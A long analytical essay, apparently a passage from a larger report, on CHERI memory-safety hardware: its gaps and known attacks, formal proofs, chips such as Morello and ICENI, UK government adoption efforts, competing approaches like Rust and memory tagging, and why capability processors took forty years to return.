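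Running the attacks gives better evidence than judging them on paper. The blogger roundofthree ran them against a version of the web server Nginx in which the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a security competition, had planted flaws. Turning on revocation would have made one use-after-free attack infeasible. CheriBSD's memory allocator also caught a double free, an error that the processor alone does not detect. The server also crashed on two buffer overflows that the organisers had not listed.

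UKRI goes much further than any of these studies, stating that CHERI could have prevented 100% of the known memory-safety flaws in the millions of lines of old code that its programme recompiled. That might be true of a particular set of flaws, as it was of the eight serious ones in the desktop libraries, but Microsoft's analysis had found five years earlier that it is not true of memory-safety flaws in general.

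### Memory errors that stay within the rules

Some memory errors get past CHERI because every pointer involved is valid. Take a record that contains a name and a flag:

```c
struct account {
    char name[16];
    char is_admin;
};
```

Suppose a record contains a 16-byte field called `name`, followed by a field called `is_admin`. If a program copies 17 bytes into `name`, the last byte goes into `is_admin`. The pointer's bounds normally cover the whole record, so a CHERI processor allows the write, and the user may become an administrator. A compiler option can give each field its own bounds, but it is off by default, partly because C programs often start from a pointer to one field and work back to the record that contains it, which narrower bounds would prevent.

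Type confusion is another gap. If a program mistakes one kind of object for another, it may read a valid pointer from the wrong field and use it for the wrong purpose. CHERI distinguishes pointers from integers, and code from data, but it does not check whether a pointer leads to the right type of object. Type confusion made up 14% of Microsoft's memory-safety flaws in 2019, according to Gülmez and colleagues.

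Revocation sweeps also leave out the stack, because functions reuse its memory too often for sweeping to be practical. A pointer to a function's temporary data can therefore remain usable after the function returns. Watson and colleagues say that such errors are fairly common in C++, and that no obvious compiler technique prevents them the way clearing memory prevents the use of uninitialised data.

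Joly and Amar (2021), in a talk based on Microsoft's analysis, showed that gaps like these can be enough for an attack. They added a stack bug of this kind to a web browser's JavaScript engine running on CheriBSD and used it to run a system command. They could not forge or alter a pointer, so they moved valid ones to places where the program would misuse them. In a separate test, they found that the engine gave its objects bounds of 16 kilobytes, so they could read from one object into the next, as on an ordinary computer. They still considered CHERI a "game changer", because attackers usually begin by corrupting a pointer to reach any memory they like, and that step no longer works. The CHERI team took the results into account when it decided to seal every pointer that controls where a program goes next.

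Uninitialised memory may be easier to handle. Gülmez and colleagues extended CHERI with capabilities that let a program read only what it has already written. Their prototype caught every uninitialised read in a standard set of tests, with six false alarms. It slowed programs by about 3.5% beyond CHERI's own overhead.

### What the proofs cover

A proof can show that CHERI's rules hold for every program an attacker might write, which testing cannot do because nobody can run them all. Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* that Morello's instruction set enforces monotonicity until the next domain crossing. They translated Arm's official specification of the instruction set into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof.

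That result holds only until execution crosses into another domain, which is where compartments most need protection. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) addresses the next part of the problem by proving that software components can keep their private state secure alongside arbitrary unknown code.

Both proofs are about the specification, which a chip with a design mistake might not follow. Ploix (2026), of the open-source chip developer lowRISC, warns that CHERI is hard to implement and that small bugs affect its security. lowRISC is therefore trying to prove that complete processor cores match their specifications. Nobody has done this for the Morello chip. Morello's short timetable also meant that it was checked less thoroughly than a commercial processor would be, according to CHERI Alliance's *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility*.

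The proofs also take the first capabilities as given. If trusted software hands out one that is too broad, the processor will still enforce its bounds as set. Li and colleagues found an example in CheriBSD's kernel, where a widely used macro returns a capability for all of physical memory. The developers had written a safer version that covers a single page, but had switched only 107 of the 401 uses to it. Participants in a public hacking exercise sponsored by DARPA found two flaws in CHERI's trusted software.

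### Escaping from a compartment

Memory safety protects a program from its programmers' mistakes. Compartmentalization is harder because it must contain code that an attacker already controls, such as a library the attacker tampered with before an application's developers downloaded it.

In *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) assumed that the hardware was secure and ruled out direct attacks through system calls. They agree that CHERI blocks memory corruption, but they found four ways for a malicious library to escape its compartment. In their final demonstration, the library obtained the main program's private key.

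All four depended on capabilities that trusted software had leaked. Some came from the dynamic linker, which loads libraries while a program runs and holds capabilities for all of them. Others remained on the stack or heap because nothing had cleared them. A single leaked capability can be serious because the memory it gives access to may contain more capabilities, which may give access to still others.

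The developers of these two experimental operating systems can correct the faults, and researchers had predicted both kinds of leak. But the results are a reason not to treat compartments as a finished feature of CHERI. The hardware can enforce a boundary only if the linker, the allocator and every routine that crosses the boundary leave no usable capability on the wrong side.

Even if the software were correct, programmers would still have to decide where to put the compartment boundaries. A mail program's encryption library needs the user's private key, so a compromised version can misuse the key without escaping its compartment. If the programmer puts the image decoder in the same compartment, a bug in the decoder exposes the key too. CAP's designers also had trouble keeping rights narrow, and the desktop team warned that some of its proposed boundaries might prove impractical.

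### Attacks on the hardware itself

CHERI's memory bounds do not close side channels, which can let an attacker learn a secret without reading it. For example, if a decryption routine takes longer with some keys than with others, a program that times it may be able to work out the key. The Morello proofs don't address this either, because they are based on an instruction-set specification, which describes the result of each instruction but not how long it takes.

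In a fault injection attack, the attacker disturbs the chip, for example through its power supply, to try to flip a stored bit or make the processor skip a check. CHERI's designers exclude physical attacks from its guarantees, but an attacker may well have physical access to a car or a household device. Some methods don't require physical access. In Rowhammer attacks, a program accesses memory so intensively that bits change in neighbouring cells.

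Schreyer's thesis, written with the telecoms company Ericsson, tested what such faults could do to pure-capability programs. One or two faults were enough to defeat CHERI's protection against buffer overflows, use after free, and attacks that redirect a program. The experiments ran in an emulator, which can change exactly the right bit at the right moment. A real attacker would have much less control, so these counts are a lower limit on the faults a real attack would need. CHERI still makes attacks harder, because on an ordinary processor an attacker can exploit the same software bugs without any faults.

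Schreyer suggests several defences, including performing critical checks twice and protecting capabilities in memory with error-correcting codes. Using these codes would rule out storing tags in the error-correction bits, which Morello can do.

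## From the Morello prototype to products

Arm never intended to sell Morello, so CHERI could reach ordinary customers only through other chips. By December 2026, SCI Semiconductor, a British start-up, had made the first samples of a CHERI microcontroller, the kind of small processor found in electricity meters and industrial sensors. No phone, PC or server on the market had a CHERI processor at that time.

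### The deadlock between chips and software

UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote about the Digital Security by Design programme, attributes the lack of secure processors to a deadlock. Chip makers won't build hardware that has no software, because nobody would buy it, and software developers won't write for hardware that doesn't exist. Buyers could break the deadlock by asking for safer products, but most don't know about the risk. Many consumers say they worry about security, but few will pay extra for it.

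The programme originally planned for Arm to include CHERI in a standard processor design, which at least one of the big operating systems would then support. In July 2025, the evaluators concluded that this was "not likely in the medium term". They described updating all the software as prohibitive unless a major supplier of phones or software demanded it. Chip designers would also have to find room for CHERI among the other features their customers want.

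The evaluators also cite evidence that CHERI requires few changes to code, but a phone runs software from thousands of companies, and each would have to recompile and test its programs even if it changed only a few lines. A company that makes electricity substation controllers usually decides what software runs on them, and has to rebuild that software for a new chip anyway. The deadlock is therefore much weaker for microcontrollers, which is probably why the first products are appearing there.

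### CHERIoT and the ICENI chip

Microsoft announced its microcontroller version of CHERI, later named CHERIoT, in September 2022. Its processor design, CHERIoT-Ibex, extends a small open-source RISC-V core from lowRISC. Addresses on these chips are 32 bits long, so a capability takes 64 bits instead of 128. The chips have no memory management unit and rely entirely on capabilities to keep programs apart.

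CHERIoT's developers wrote a new operating system alongside the processor, which is practical on a device with so little software. They also chose the variant of RISC-V with 16 registers instead of 32, because a larger set would slow down switching between compartments.

CHERIoT also disables pointers to freed memory sooner than CheriBSD, where they keep working until the next sweep. When a CHERIoT program frees memory, the allocator marks that memory in a table. The processor checks the table every time a program loads a capability, and clears the tag if the capability points to freed memory. A sweep is still necessary before the memory can be reused.

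The CHERIoT project released version 1.0 of its specification in November 2025. The instruction set had not changed since December 2024, and the developers expect to support it for the next decade. This stability matters to chip makers because they cannot alter a processor once they have sold it.

SCI's ICENI chip uses the CHERIoT-Ibex core. Ferris and Povey (2025) set out a schedule for the chip in *Project Sunburst* in April 2025. Povey is SCI's chief executive.

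| | Plan in April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First chips | Last quarter of 2025 | Back from the factory by March 2026 |
| Top speed | 300 MHz | 250 MHz |
| High-volume production | First quarter of 2026 | Still raising money to increase production in September 2026 |

These delays are modest for a new company's first chip. The speed and the March date come from a post on the CHERIoT website by a co-founder of SCI.

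SCI had orders worth more than £2 million by September 2026, along with government contracts totalling £7.7 million, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). The order book is small for a chip maker, and the government contracts are worth almost four times as much, though the article repeats the company's description of demand as "overwhelming". It mentions no deliveries in volume. In November, Hackett's trade magazine notice, *SCI Semiconductor* (2026), still described the company as "developing" ICENI. The available evidence suggests that SCI has supplied samples of the chip but has not yet shipped it in quantity.

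SCI also describes ICENI as the world's first memory-safe computer chip. Morello enforced memory safety in hardware four years earlier, so the description is wrong unless it refers only to chips for sale. The CHERIoT post makes the narrower claim that ICENI is the first CHERIoT design in silicon.

### Other companies' designs

Codasip sells processor designs that its customers build into chips. In October 2023 it announced the X730, which it called the first commercial implementation of CHERI. The evaluators noted in mid-2025 that it was not yet available to buy. The X730 is much more capable than ICENI. It has 64-bit addresses and a memory management unit, and it can run converted versions of Linux and FreeBSD.

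| Company | What it has | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | Morello, with roughly 1,000 chips made | Shipped, for research only |
| lowRISC | Sonata, an FPGA board that costs about £340 | On sale to developers |
| SCI Semiconductor | ICENI microcontroller | First chips made, orders taken |
| Codasip | X730 and a second CHERI processor design | Announced as designs for other companies' chips |
| Secqai | CHERI processors planned for 2025 | Announced |
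| EnSilica | Membership of a UK adoption group | Taking part, no product announced with it |

EnSilica designs chips for other companies. Its April 2026 announcement, *EnSilica selected for UK CHERI Adoption Collective*, is about joining the group, not launching a product.

Predicted shipping dates for all these chips have tended to be too early. In November 2024, Watson and colleagues expected the first production CHERI chips based on RISC-V to ship in 2025. In summer 2025, the evaluators still expected them by the end of the year or in early 2026.

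### A common standard for RISC-V

Any company can design a RISC-V processor, so several could add CHERI in incompatible ways. Each version would need its own compiler and operating system, which would worsen the deadlock. RISC-V International, the body that maintains the instruction set, is writing a common standard called RVY.

Kurd (2025), in *CHERI-RISC-V Standardisation*, reported that the draft specification was 278 pages long in April 2025. By May 2026, RISC-V International had marked it "Stable", but the draft carries a warning to "assume anything could still change", though its editors expect only limited changes. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* lists stabilisation as the third of six stages. After that come a freeze, 30 days of public review and a board vote.

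The draft allows more than one format for capabilities, because a 32-bit chip has too few spare bits for one format to suit every device. Programs that don't depend on the exact layout of the bits can use the same source code with every format. The draft includes CHERIoT's extensions, and the CHERIoT project plans to base version 2.0 on the common standard without requiring programmers to rewrite their code.

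RVY's memory protection is closer to completion than some of the features developers might use for compartments. The general instructions for sealing and unsealing capabilities are still experimental, although a simpler instruction for making sealed entry capabilities is in the stable part. Support for hypervisors, the programs that run several operating systems on one machine, is also still experimental.

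CHERI's developers are also working to add support for it to standard software tools. Until now, they have maintained their own modified versions of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. In January 2026, *Introduce RVY extension feature* (Richardson, 2026) proposed a first patch to add RVY to LLVM itself. If LLVM's maintainers accept the full set of changes, chip makers will no longer need a separate compiler for CHERI.

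### What Arm has said about a successor

Arm's position has changed little since it announced Morello. The University of Cambridge's *The Arm Morello Board* quotes Arm's 2019 statement that Morello would be the only physical version of the prototype architecture. Arm expected to carry successful ideas into its mainstream architecture but did not promise that Morello programs would run on later processors.

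By 2025, Arm had told the evaluators that it remained interested in CHERI and was designing its own compartment technology to be compatible with CHERI's approach. A successor to Morello is therefore possible, but Arm has not committed to a product or a date. According to an interview on Arm's website, the company wants its research to lead to technology that interests its customers. Those customers have little reason to ask for CHERI until their software is ready.

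Researchers can still get the existing Morello boards. Eftimakis announced in *CHERI Alliance to Distribute Arm Morello Boards* that the CHERI Alliance, a trade association that promotes CHERI, had taken over distribution after the UK programme ended.

### What the UK programme achieved

The government began Digital Security by Design with £70 million and later added about £30 million from other departments. The programme also counted more than £238 million from companies, twice its target. But nearly £132 million of that was "aligned" investment, money companies spent on their own related research outside the funded projects. Most of it came from large companies such as Google and Microsoft. This spending shows interest in CHERI, but the companies might have spent some of it anyway.

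The evaluators could not settle that question because they had no comparison group. Of the 25 people they interviewed for the final report, 21 had received awards from the programme. Their surveys were also small. In one, which had 14 respondents, all six businesses that replied expected CHERI to improve productivity, but only two respondents estimated by how much, one saying 10% and the other 50%.

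The programme clearly succeeded in producing Morello and training people to use it, but its contribution to commercial products is harder to judge. Microsoft, a partner in the programme, did the initial work on CHERIoT without programme funding. Codasip also developed its processor without programme funding, after a customer asked for it. The programme then paid lowRISC to make test boards for CHERIoT, which gave other companies a cheap way to try it. The programme seems to have helped most by changing its plans when others found a better way to bring the technology to market.

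Since then, the government has concentrated on finding buyers. *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025), a policy paper from the UK's technology department (DSIT), offered up to £3 million to companies developing CHERI chips and up to £1.5 million for a contractor to find those companies' first customers. In a notice to potential contractors, DSIT wrote that it wanted to bring together a "critical mass" of businesses. Innovate UK's *Contracts for Innovation* offered up to £12 million more, in two stages, for CHERI tools and software.

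In March 2026, DSIT and its contractor, PA Consulting (2026), launched the CHERI Adoption Collective. Its members include BT, National Grid and the energy company SSE, with Codasip, EnSilica and SCI as suppliers. The reasoning is that one company's order may be too small to justify a new chip, but several companies that want similar chips can give a supplier enough confidence to invest.

Ravishankar (2026), in *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme*, describes how PA chose where to start. The team identified 25 high-risk systems across seven sectors, shortlisted six uses and obtained 15 signed letters of support. Four projects were due to begin in April 2026:

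- a device that protects high-security workstations by isolating their displays
- a module that protects satellite navigation and timing equipment
- controllers that adjust electricity use in homes and businesses
- a controller for local electricity networks

Ravishankar reports that companies move fastest when they already plan to replace equipment or face a new regulation, and that suppliers respond strongly when several buyers want the same thing. Both findings are plausible, but they come from the firm that runs the programme. A letter of support is also much weaker evidence of demand than an order.

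DSIT is separately paying the CHERI Alliance to study adoption. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026), which gives the interim results, puts the lack of chips, especially chips that can run Linux, first among the five main obstacles. The others are standards and supply chains, Linux software, examples of use, and developer tools. It also calls ICENI a prototype. The Alliance exists to promote CHERI and has SCI as a founding member, so it has little reason to understate how many chips are available.

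### Rust and memory tagging

CHERI's main competitors are already in wide use. The compiler for the Rust programming language tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory. If a function keeps a reference to memory that another part of the program may free, the program will not compile. Rust also checks array accesses while the program runs. Other memory-safe languages, such as Java and Go, use a garbage collector to avoid freeing memory too early.

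Memory-safe languages such as Rust need no new hardware, and they prevent some errors that CHERI does not, such as most type confusion. The share of Android's vulnerabilities that are memory-safety flaws has fallen steeply, which is far stronger field evidence for these languages than anything available for CHERI. But a company with ten million lines of existing C has to rewrite them to get the benefit. Rust programs can also switch off some checks in sections marked `unsafe`, and they often call libraries written in C.

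Memory tagging protects existing code on ordinary pointers. Arm's version, MTE, attaches a four-bit tag to every 16 bytes of memory and puts a matching tag in unused bits of the pointer. These tags work differently from CHERI's, which only record whether a capability is valid. Take the chat program whose forgotten pointer still leads to memory that now holds a user's permissions:

1. The allocator gives the message's memory tag 9, and the pointer carries tag 9 too.
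2. The program frees the memory. The allocator chooses a new tag at random before reusing it for the permissions.
3. The program writes through the forgotten pointer. If the new tag is anything but 9, the processor detects the mismatch and can stop the program.

There are 16 possible tags, so the bad write succeeds about one time in 16. An attacker who could restart the program after each failure would have about a 51% chance of succeeding within 11 attempts (1 − (15/16)^11). An attacker who learned the tags could do better. Protection against simple overflows can be certain, because the allocator can give neighbouring objects different tags.

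Apple built a stronger version of memory tagging, called Memory Integrity Enforcement, into the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It is always on for the kernel and more than 70 system processes, and includes measures to keep attackers from discovering the tags. Memory tagging therefore already protects consumer phones, but no consumer phone is protected by CHERI.

| | Memory-safe languages | Memory tagging | CHERI |
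|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds errors | Stops them | Stops most | Stops them, except within an object |
| Use after free | Stops it | Stops most | Stops harmful reuse, with revocation |
| Compartments within a program | Limited | No | Yes |
| Main cost | Rewriting old code | About 3% of memory for tags; 5% to 10% slower in database tests | New chips, longer pointers and some changes to code |
| Best suited to | New code | Existing code on chips with tagging | Existing C and C++ that developers can recompile |

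A fourth approach, Dover Microsystems' CoreGuard, grew out of the same DARPA programme as CHERI. According to *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor* (Turner, 2026), CoreGuard adds a circuit that checks each instruction against rules that users can program.

A company could combine these methods by writing new code in Rust and running its old C libraries in CHERI compartments. But a phone maker that already has memory tagging and is moving to safer languages would mainly gain compartments and protection that doesn't depend on chance, and these would have to justify CHERI's cost. The case for CHERI is stronger in industrial equipment, which may run old C code for decades and is often hard to patch.

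### AI and the demand for memory safety

AI now finds software flaws quickly, and organisations struggle to keep up. Today's Startup News reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that patching alone may no longer give enough protection and is urging companies to adopt memory-safe technology. According to Verizon's 2026 figures, cited by Turner, organisations fully fixed only 26% of critical flaws in 2025, and 31% of breaches began with attacks on software flaws.

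This strengthens the argument for CHERI, because the hardware can block attacks on flaws that nobody has found or patched. Povey told Today's Startup News that AI's discoveries had made people take memory safety seriously at last. But Povey sells memory-safe chips, and £2 million of orders is little evidence of a rush to buy them. PA's letters of support aren't evidence of one either, because they date from late 2025, before the surge in demand he describes. AI can also reduce the need for CHERI by helping developers find flaws before they release a product.

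AI's effect on how much work it takes to change code could matter more. AI should be good at converting C programs to CHERI, since most need few changes and the processor stops at the exact instruction that breaks a rule. That would make the software half of the deadlock easier to solve. But AI can also translate C into Rust, which runs on the chips people already own. If those translations become easy and reliable, CHERI will lose much of its advantage in protecting old code.

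The result of either kind of conversion still has to be tested, which is expensive for equipment that controls a power network. CHERI would probably remain attractive to owners who are unwilling to replace software that has worked for years, or who need compartments to contain code they don't trust. AI can't do much about the other half of the deadlock in the short term, because a chip still takes months to manufacture. SCI joined lowRISC's project in October 2024 and had its first ICENI chips about 17 months later, even though it started from an existing open-source processor.

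## Why the revival took forty years

The capability designs of the 1970s were only partly sound, CHERI is only partly the same idea, and some people did use capabilities in the forty years between. This differs from the common account and changes what needs explaining.

### How sound the early designs were

The basic mechanism worked, and no early system failed because programs could forge capabilities or escape their bounds. The problems were in the systems built around it. CAP's tree of processes undermined its protected procedures, CAL-TSS couldn't rebuild its C-lists from disk, and the 432 changed protection domains on every call.

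Wilkes, who had brought the idea of capabilities from Chicago to Cambridge, had lost faith in it by 1990. In *A Perspective on Computer Progress in the Last Five Years*, he called capabilities "disappointing" in practice, partly because the software to manage them was more complex than expected. They were still attractive in theory, since they made it easy to verify that running code could reach what it needed and nothing else. But he concluded that the model "cannot be efficiently implemented".

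The survey gives no measurements to support this, and the Morello processor has since checked every memory reference with modest overhead. However, Wilkes was thinking of systems that keep protection domains small and switch between them constantly. Morello's SPECint results are much weaker evidence about such systems, because the benchmarks did not divide programs into compartments.

### What CHERI kept and what it dropped

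The early capability machines were complete systems with their own ways of storing data and organising the operating system, and CHERI adopted only some of their design.

| Feature | Early examples | In CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| References that programs cannot forge | System 250, CAP | Kept |
| Bounds and access rights for each reference | System 250, CAP | Kept |
| Controlled entry to another protection domain | CAP | Kept, as sealed capabilities |
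| Central table of objects | System 250, iAPX 432 | Dropped; each capability contains its own bounds |
| Single-level storage, in which programs address disk and memory alike | System/38 | Dropped; programs use ordinary files |
| No privileged mode | CAP | Dropped; the kernel keeps its special powers |

*Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* ends with six benefits of capability systems and six problems. CHERI clearly keeps two of the benefits, the isolation of software components and the distinction between addresses and data. It gives up single-level storage, operation without a privileged mode, and much of the uniform naming and free sharing of objects.

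In return, it avoids two of the problems, object tables and the garbage collection of abandoned objects. It still requires searches for old capabilities, domain crossings still take time, and it is still hard to find out who has access to something.

CHERI is narrower than the capability designs that failed in the 1980s, and leaves out several of the parts that made those machines slow or complicated. It also adds compressed bounds and hybrid code, which let it run existing software. In a 2014 blog post, the computer scientist Mark Hill named this compatibility as CHERI's attraction.

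### How long the gap was

Capabilities remained in use throughout this period. Neumann lists systems from Lampson's at Berkeley through KeyKOS and EROS to seL4, a more recent operating system kernel. Amoeba, a distributed system from 1986, used a cryptographic checksum to prevent forgery, and *Notes on Virtualization* (Herbert, 2015) reports that designers have widely adopted this technique since. IBM sold machines with tagged pointers throughout, although user programs lost the full capabilities. Capability hardware was missing only from the processors that most people use, which had never had it.

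The length of the gap depends on which events mark its start and end:

| Starting from | Years to the start of CHERI (2010) | Years to Morello (2022) | Years to the first ICENI chips (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and Van Horn's paper (1966) | 44 | 56 | 60 |
| CAP enters service (1976) | 34 | 46 | 50 |
| Intel launches the 432 (1981) | 29 | 41 | 45 |
| Intel discontinues the 432 (1986) | 24 | 36 | 40 |

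The two generations of hardware were roughly forty years apart, but the period in which few people worked on capability processors lasted only about 24 years. Even during that period, MIT worked on the M-Machine in the 1990s. Researchers then developed CHERI from 2010 to 2022.

Three things need explaining: why the early machines had no successors in the 1980s, why so few people tried again before 2010, and why CHERI then took 12 years to reach a fast chip. CHERI took that long because the team had to revise the design repeatedly, convert a large amount of software and persuade a chip maker to take part. The other two are harder to explain and may have different causes.

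### Costly memory and logic

Cost alone cannot explain the gap. It clearly hurt CAP, whose designers could not afford the large memory they wanted, and the 432, whose two chips had no room for a data cache. But IBM's System/38, announced in 1978, had tagged memory and still found plenty of customers.

Cheaper memory and transistors first helped a rival approach, RISC, rather than reviving capability processors, which suggests that cost had not been the main obstacle. David Patterson of Berkeley, who coined the term RISC, argued that as the relative cost of processing and memory fell, overly complex instruction sets began to hurt performance.

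Wilkes's survey attributes the delay to a change in processor design. When main memory was slow, designers kept the processor busy by packing as much work as possible into each instruction, which a microprogram carried out step by step. CAP's capability lookups suited this style. By the early 1980s, caches could deliver instructions much faster. RISC designers then built simple instructions directly into the circuits and overlapped them, with at least three in progress at once. According to Wilkes, the resulting processors were almost twice as fast as those they replaced, took half as long to design and needed much less space on the chip.

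Designers did not use the space they saved for security. Wilkes lists their priorities as the processor itself, a multiplier, a floating-point unit and a memory management unit. If speed was the main aim, any further space should go to making these faster or adding cache. By 1990, therefore, the drawback that mattered was the speed a designer gave up by using transistors for something else.

### The race for speed

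Wilkes thought it "perhaps just as well" that attempts to build security into processors had failed, because such processors "would have been left behind in the race".

Ordinary microprocessors improved by roughly 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, according to Allan (2026) in *The computer at the bottom of a canal*. At that rate, they would catch up in 20 months with a special processor designed to be twice as fast as anything on the market. If the special processor were three years late, ordinary ones would be 3.5 times as fast as when it was due, and it would be well behind. Makers of fault-tolerant computers had the same trouble. Herbert notes that the extra design work often left their hardware a generation behind.

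This argument applies to delays much more than to the overhead of capabilities. Watson and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 6% on their improved version of Morello. With growth at 52% a year, a 6% slowdown equals seven weeks of progress. By the late 2010s, growth had fallen to a few percent a year, and at 3% the same slowdown equals two years of progress. The end of rapid growth made it easier for a small team to keep up, but it also made any remaining overhead more noticeable.

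RISC processors can support capabilities. The first CHERI processors were RISC designs, and CHERI's checks are simple enough to build directly into the circuits. In a 2015 talk that Neumann summarises, Patterson counted capability addressing among the great ideas that computing lost in the RISC revolution. RISC designers had good evidence against large microprograms and complicated instructions, but they discarded capabilities along with the machines that contained them, without testing whether a simple capability would be too slow.

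### The Linn Rekursiv

Linn Products, a Glasgow maker of expensive record players, provides a good test of these explanations. In the early 1980s, its founder, Ivor Tiefenbrun, wanted the factory's software to contain an object for every turntable, recording its history through assembly, testing and repair. Linn's programmers wrote an object-oriented language for this, but it ran too slowly on the company's VAX computers, so Tiefenbrun decided to build a faster computer.

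Linn set up a subsidiary in 1984 with its own money and, by Allan's account, roughly £10 million from the UK government. The subsidiary produced the Rekursiv, a set of four chips designed under David Harland. Its programs never handled memory addresses. Each object had a 40-bit number, which one of the chips used to look up the object's location, type and size. If a program tried to access data past the end of an array, the hardware stopped it. The hardware could also move objects around in memory without changing any references to them, and it treated memory and disk as a single store. Allan mentions no separate rights to read or write, so the Rekursiv closely resembled the capability machines but did not fully qualify as one.

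Linn's Rekursiv appeared in 1988. Tech Monitor observed that most leading-edge development was then going into reduced instruction sets and that Linn had "gone off in the opposite direction". Linn claimed that the Rekursiv would run Lisp, a language popular in AI research, 20 times as fast as a specialised Lisp workstation. The figure came from Linn's own simulations, and nobody reproduced it.

In a 1993 newsgroup post, *Rekursiv chip (pretty long)*, James Lothian, who spent two and a half years programming the Rekursiv, explained why it failed. He wrote that Linn failed to get a patent in Japan, was in financial difficulty, and had nobody who knew how to market a computer. Harland stopped coming to work after a Linn van hit his Porsche and the company wouldn't pay for the repairs. But Lothian mainly blamed timing. Harland's team had designed the machine to compete with VAXes, and by the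 time it was ready to sell, Intel's 486 and Sun's SPARC, a RISC processor, had made it more or less obsolete. Linn sold about 30 machines. Lothian thought the Rekursiv could have succeeded only if a big computer manufacturer had paid for regular improvements.

The design may also have been at fault. *Performance evaluation of the Rekursiv object oriented computer* (Cockshott, 1992) timed procedure calls, list processing and array access on the Rekursiv and other processors. The tests used PS-algol, which keeps its objects on disk between runs, as the Rekursiv was meant to do. Even so, Cockshott found drawbacks in the machine's architecture for such languages.

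The Rekursiv is strong evidence for the race explanation, since its designers lost their market while still turning a prototype into a product. It is also evidence against blaming a lack of public money. According to Jim, a user at Strathclyde University, the UK government bought a handful of the boards and passed them to universities. The Morello programme did much the same decades later, with far more boards and software. A big manufacturer might not have saved the Rekursiv either, since Intel could not save its own 432.

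Allan goes too far in concluding that Linn was right about almost everything except the decade. CHERI doesn't use the Rekursiv's object numbers, single store or hardware garbage collector. The two share the idea that hardware should check the bounds of each reference, but that idea was already old when Linn began.

### C and Unix

In 1984, Levy expected capability machines to succeed or fail with object-based programming. Object-oriented languages did succeed, but mostly on conventional processors, so programmers could have objects without special hardware. By 1984, Berkeley's SOAR project was running Smalltalk, a leading object-oriented language, at good speed on a simple chip with 35,000 transistors, while the 432 had more than 160,000 components.

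C and Unix affected capability machines more directly. Unix began as a research system at Bell Laboratories, where programmers rewrote it in C. Programs reached the operating system through a standard library of C routines, so, as Herbert explains, people could move programs to a different processor by recompiling them. Wilkes adds that Unix spread because it already ran on several processors and had no rival of comparable merit when customers wanted an operating system that did not tie them to one manufacturer. He also attributes its spread to the developers of the first workstations, who were Unix enthusiasts.

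Unix needs a privileged mode, and C programs do arithmetic on pointers and often store them in integers. Machines like CAP supported none of this. Once customers wanted Unix, a new processor had to run C well, and the easiest way was to treat pointers as plain numbers. Personal computers also tied programmers to conventional hardware. IBM hoped to sell 250,000 PCs by 1986 and eventually sold 100 million, all of which ran software for the 8086, Intel's emergency replacement for the 432.

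According to Wilkes, Unix took operating system security "back to square one". Its designers wanted flexibility and power, which conflicted with security. Programmers who had spent a decade repairing the older systems had to start again.

The System/38 supports this explanation, since its tagged pointers survived in a market where C had little influence. The machine's first customers wrote in COBOL and RPG III, and IBM's translator hid the hardware from their programs.

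In *The Rise of Worse is Better*, the Lisp programmer Richard Gabriel offers a general theory of why systems like C and Unix win. Gabriel contrasts two styles of design. In the first, which Gabriel calls "the right thing", correctness is compulsory, and a simple interface matters more than a simple implementation. In the second, designers put a simple implementation first and accept some faults. Gabriel gives early Unix and C as examples of the second style. C's arrays fit it well, because leaving out bounds checks simplifies the compiler but leaves the programmer to prevent out-of-bounds accesses.

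Gabriel compares such a system to a virus. It has to be basically good and easy to move to new machines. Once it spreads, its users learn to expect less, and then many people improve it until it is almost the right thing. In his example, Lisp compilers in 1987 were about as good as C compilers, but far more experts wanted to improve the C ones. CHERI could be a late case of the same process, since it repairs C's pointers instead of asking programmers to give up C.

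The theory is hard to test, because people can usually find some respect in which the winner was worse. The 432 lost partly because it was slow, and no customer would call a slow processor "the right thing". Gabriel was also unsure about the theory. In *Worse is Better is Worse*, written under the name Nickieben Bourbaki, he called his decision to publish it "dangerously wrong". The theory is better at describing how C spread than at explaining why nobody added bounds checks to the hardware sooner.

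### Little demand for protection

Hill attributes the decline to virtual memory, which protected whole pages and was faster, and to the belief that such coarse protection was enough. For most computers in 1990, that belief was reasonable. Wilkes describes departmental machines whose users trusted one another and did not need barriers between them. The sensible precaution was to keep strangers out by controlling who could log in. Companies had to justify security spending like any other expense, and managers who had not yet had a bad experience preferred not to know about the risks.

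Keeping strangers out doesn't help when a trusted program opens a malicious file or web page. Network attacks gradually made this the more serious problem, but they began long before CHERI. Wilkes wrote that worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, had recently alerted users to the danger. The best known, the Morris worm of 1988, spread partly through a buffer overflow, 22 years before CHERI began. In the meantime, companies relied on patches, randomised addresses and languages with built-in checks, all of which worked on the processors they already had.

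Virtual machines, which let one computer run several operating systems as if each had the machine to itself, are a useful comparison. IBM developed them in the 1960s, but Herbert reports that after about 1975 they hardly appeared at the leading operating systems conference for nearly 20 years. Research resumed in the mid-1990s, and PC owners soon wanted to run programs written for different operating systems on one machine. PC processors were badly suited to this, so companies sold software that worked around the problem with some loss of speed. Hardware support arrived in 2006.

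Buyers wanted virtual machines enough to put up with slow ones, and hardware support followed. No comparable group was asking for capabilities. The CHERI revival began with a government research agency rather than a customer, and commercial buyers are still hesitant. Weak demand explains the long neglect quite well, but it doesn't explain why work resumed in 2010, when demand was still weak.

### Missing inventions and lost funding

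Early capability designs suited C badly. Even the CHERI team had no pointer that worked well for C until 2014, and no compact format for it until 2015. A company trying to sell a capability processor for C programs in 1990 would have had to solve the same problems first.

The M-Machine is evidence against this being the main cause. Its guarded pointers were already compact in the 1990s, and a motivated chip maker could probably have reduced the memory they wasted. Hybrid code required no scientific discovery either. It would have had no purpose in 1970, before C existed, and it became essential only after C had become dominant.

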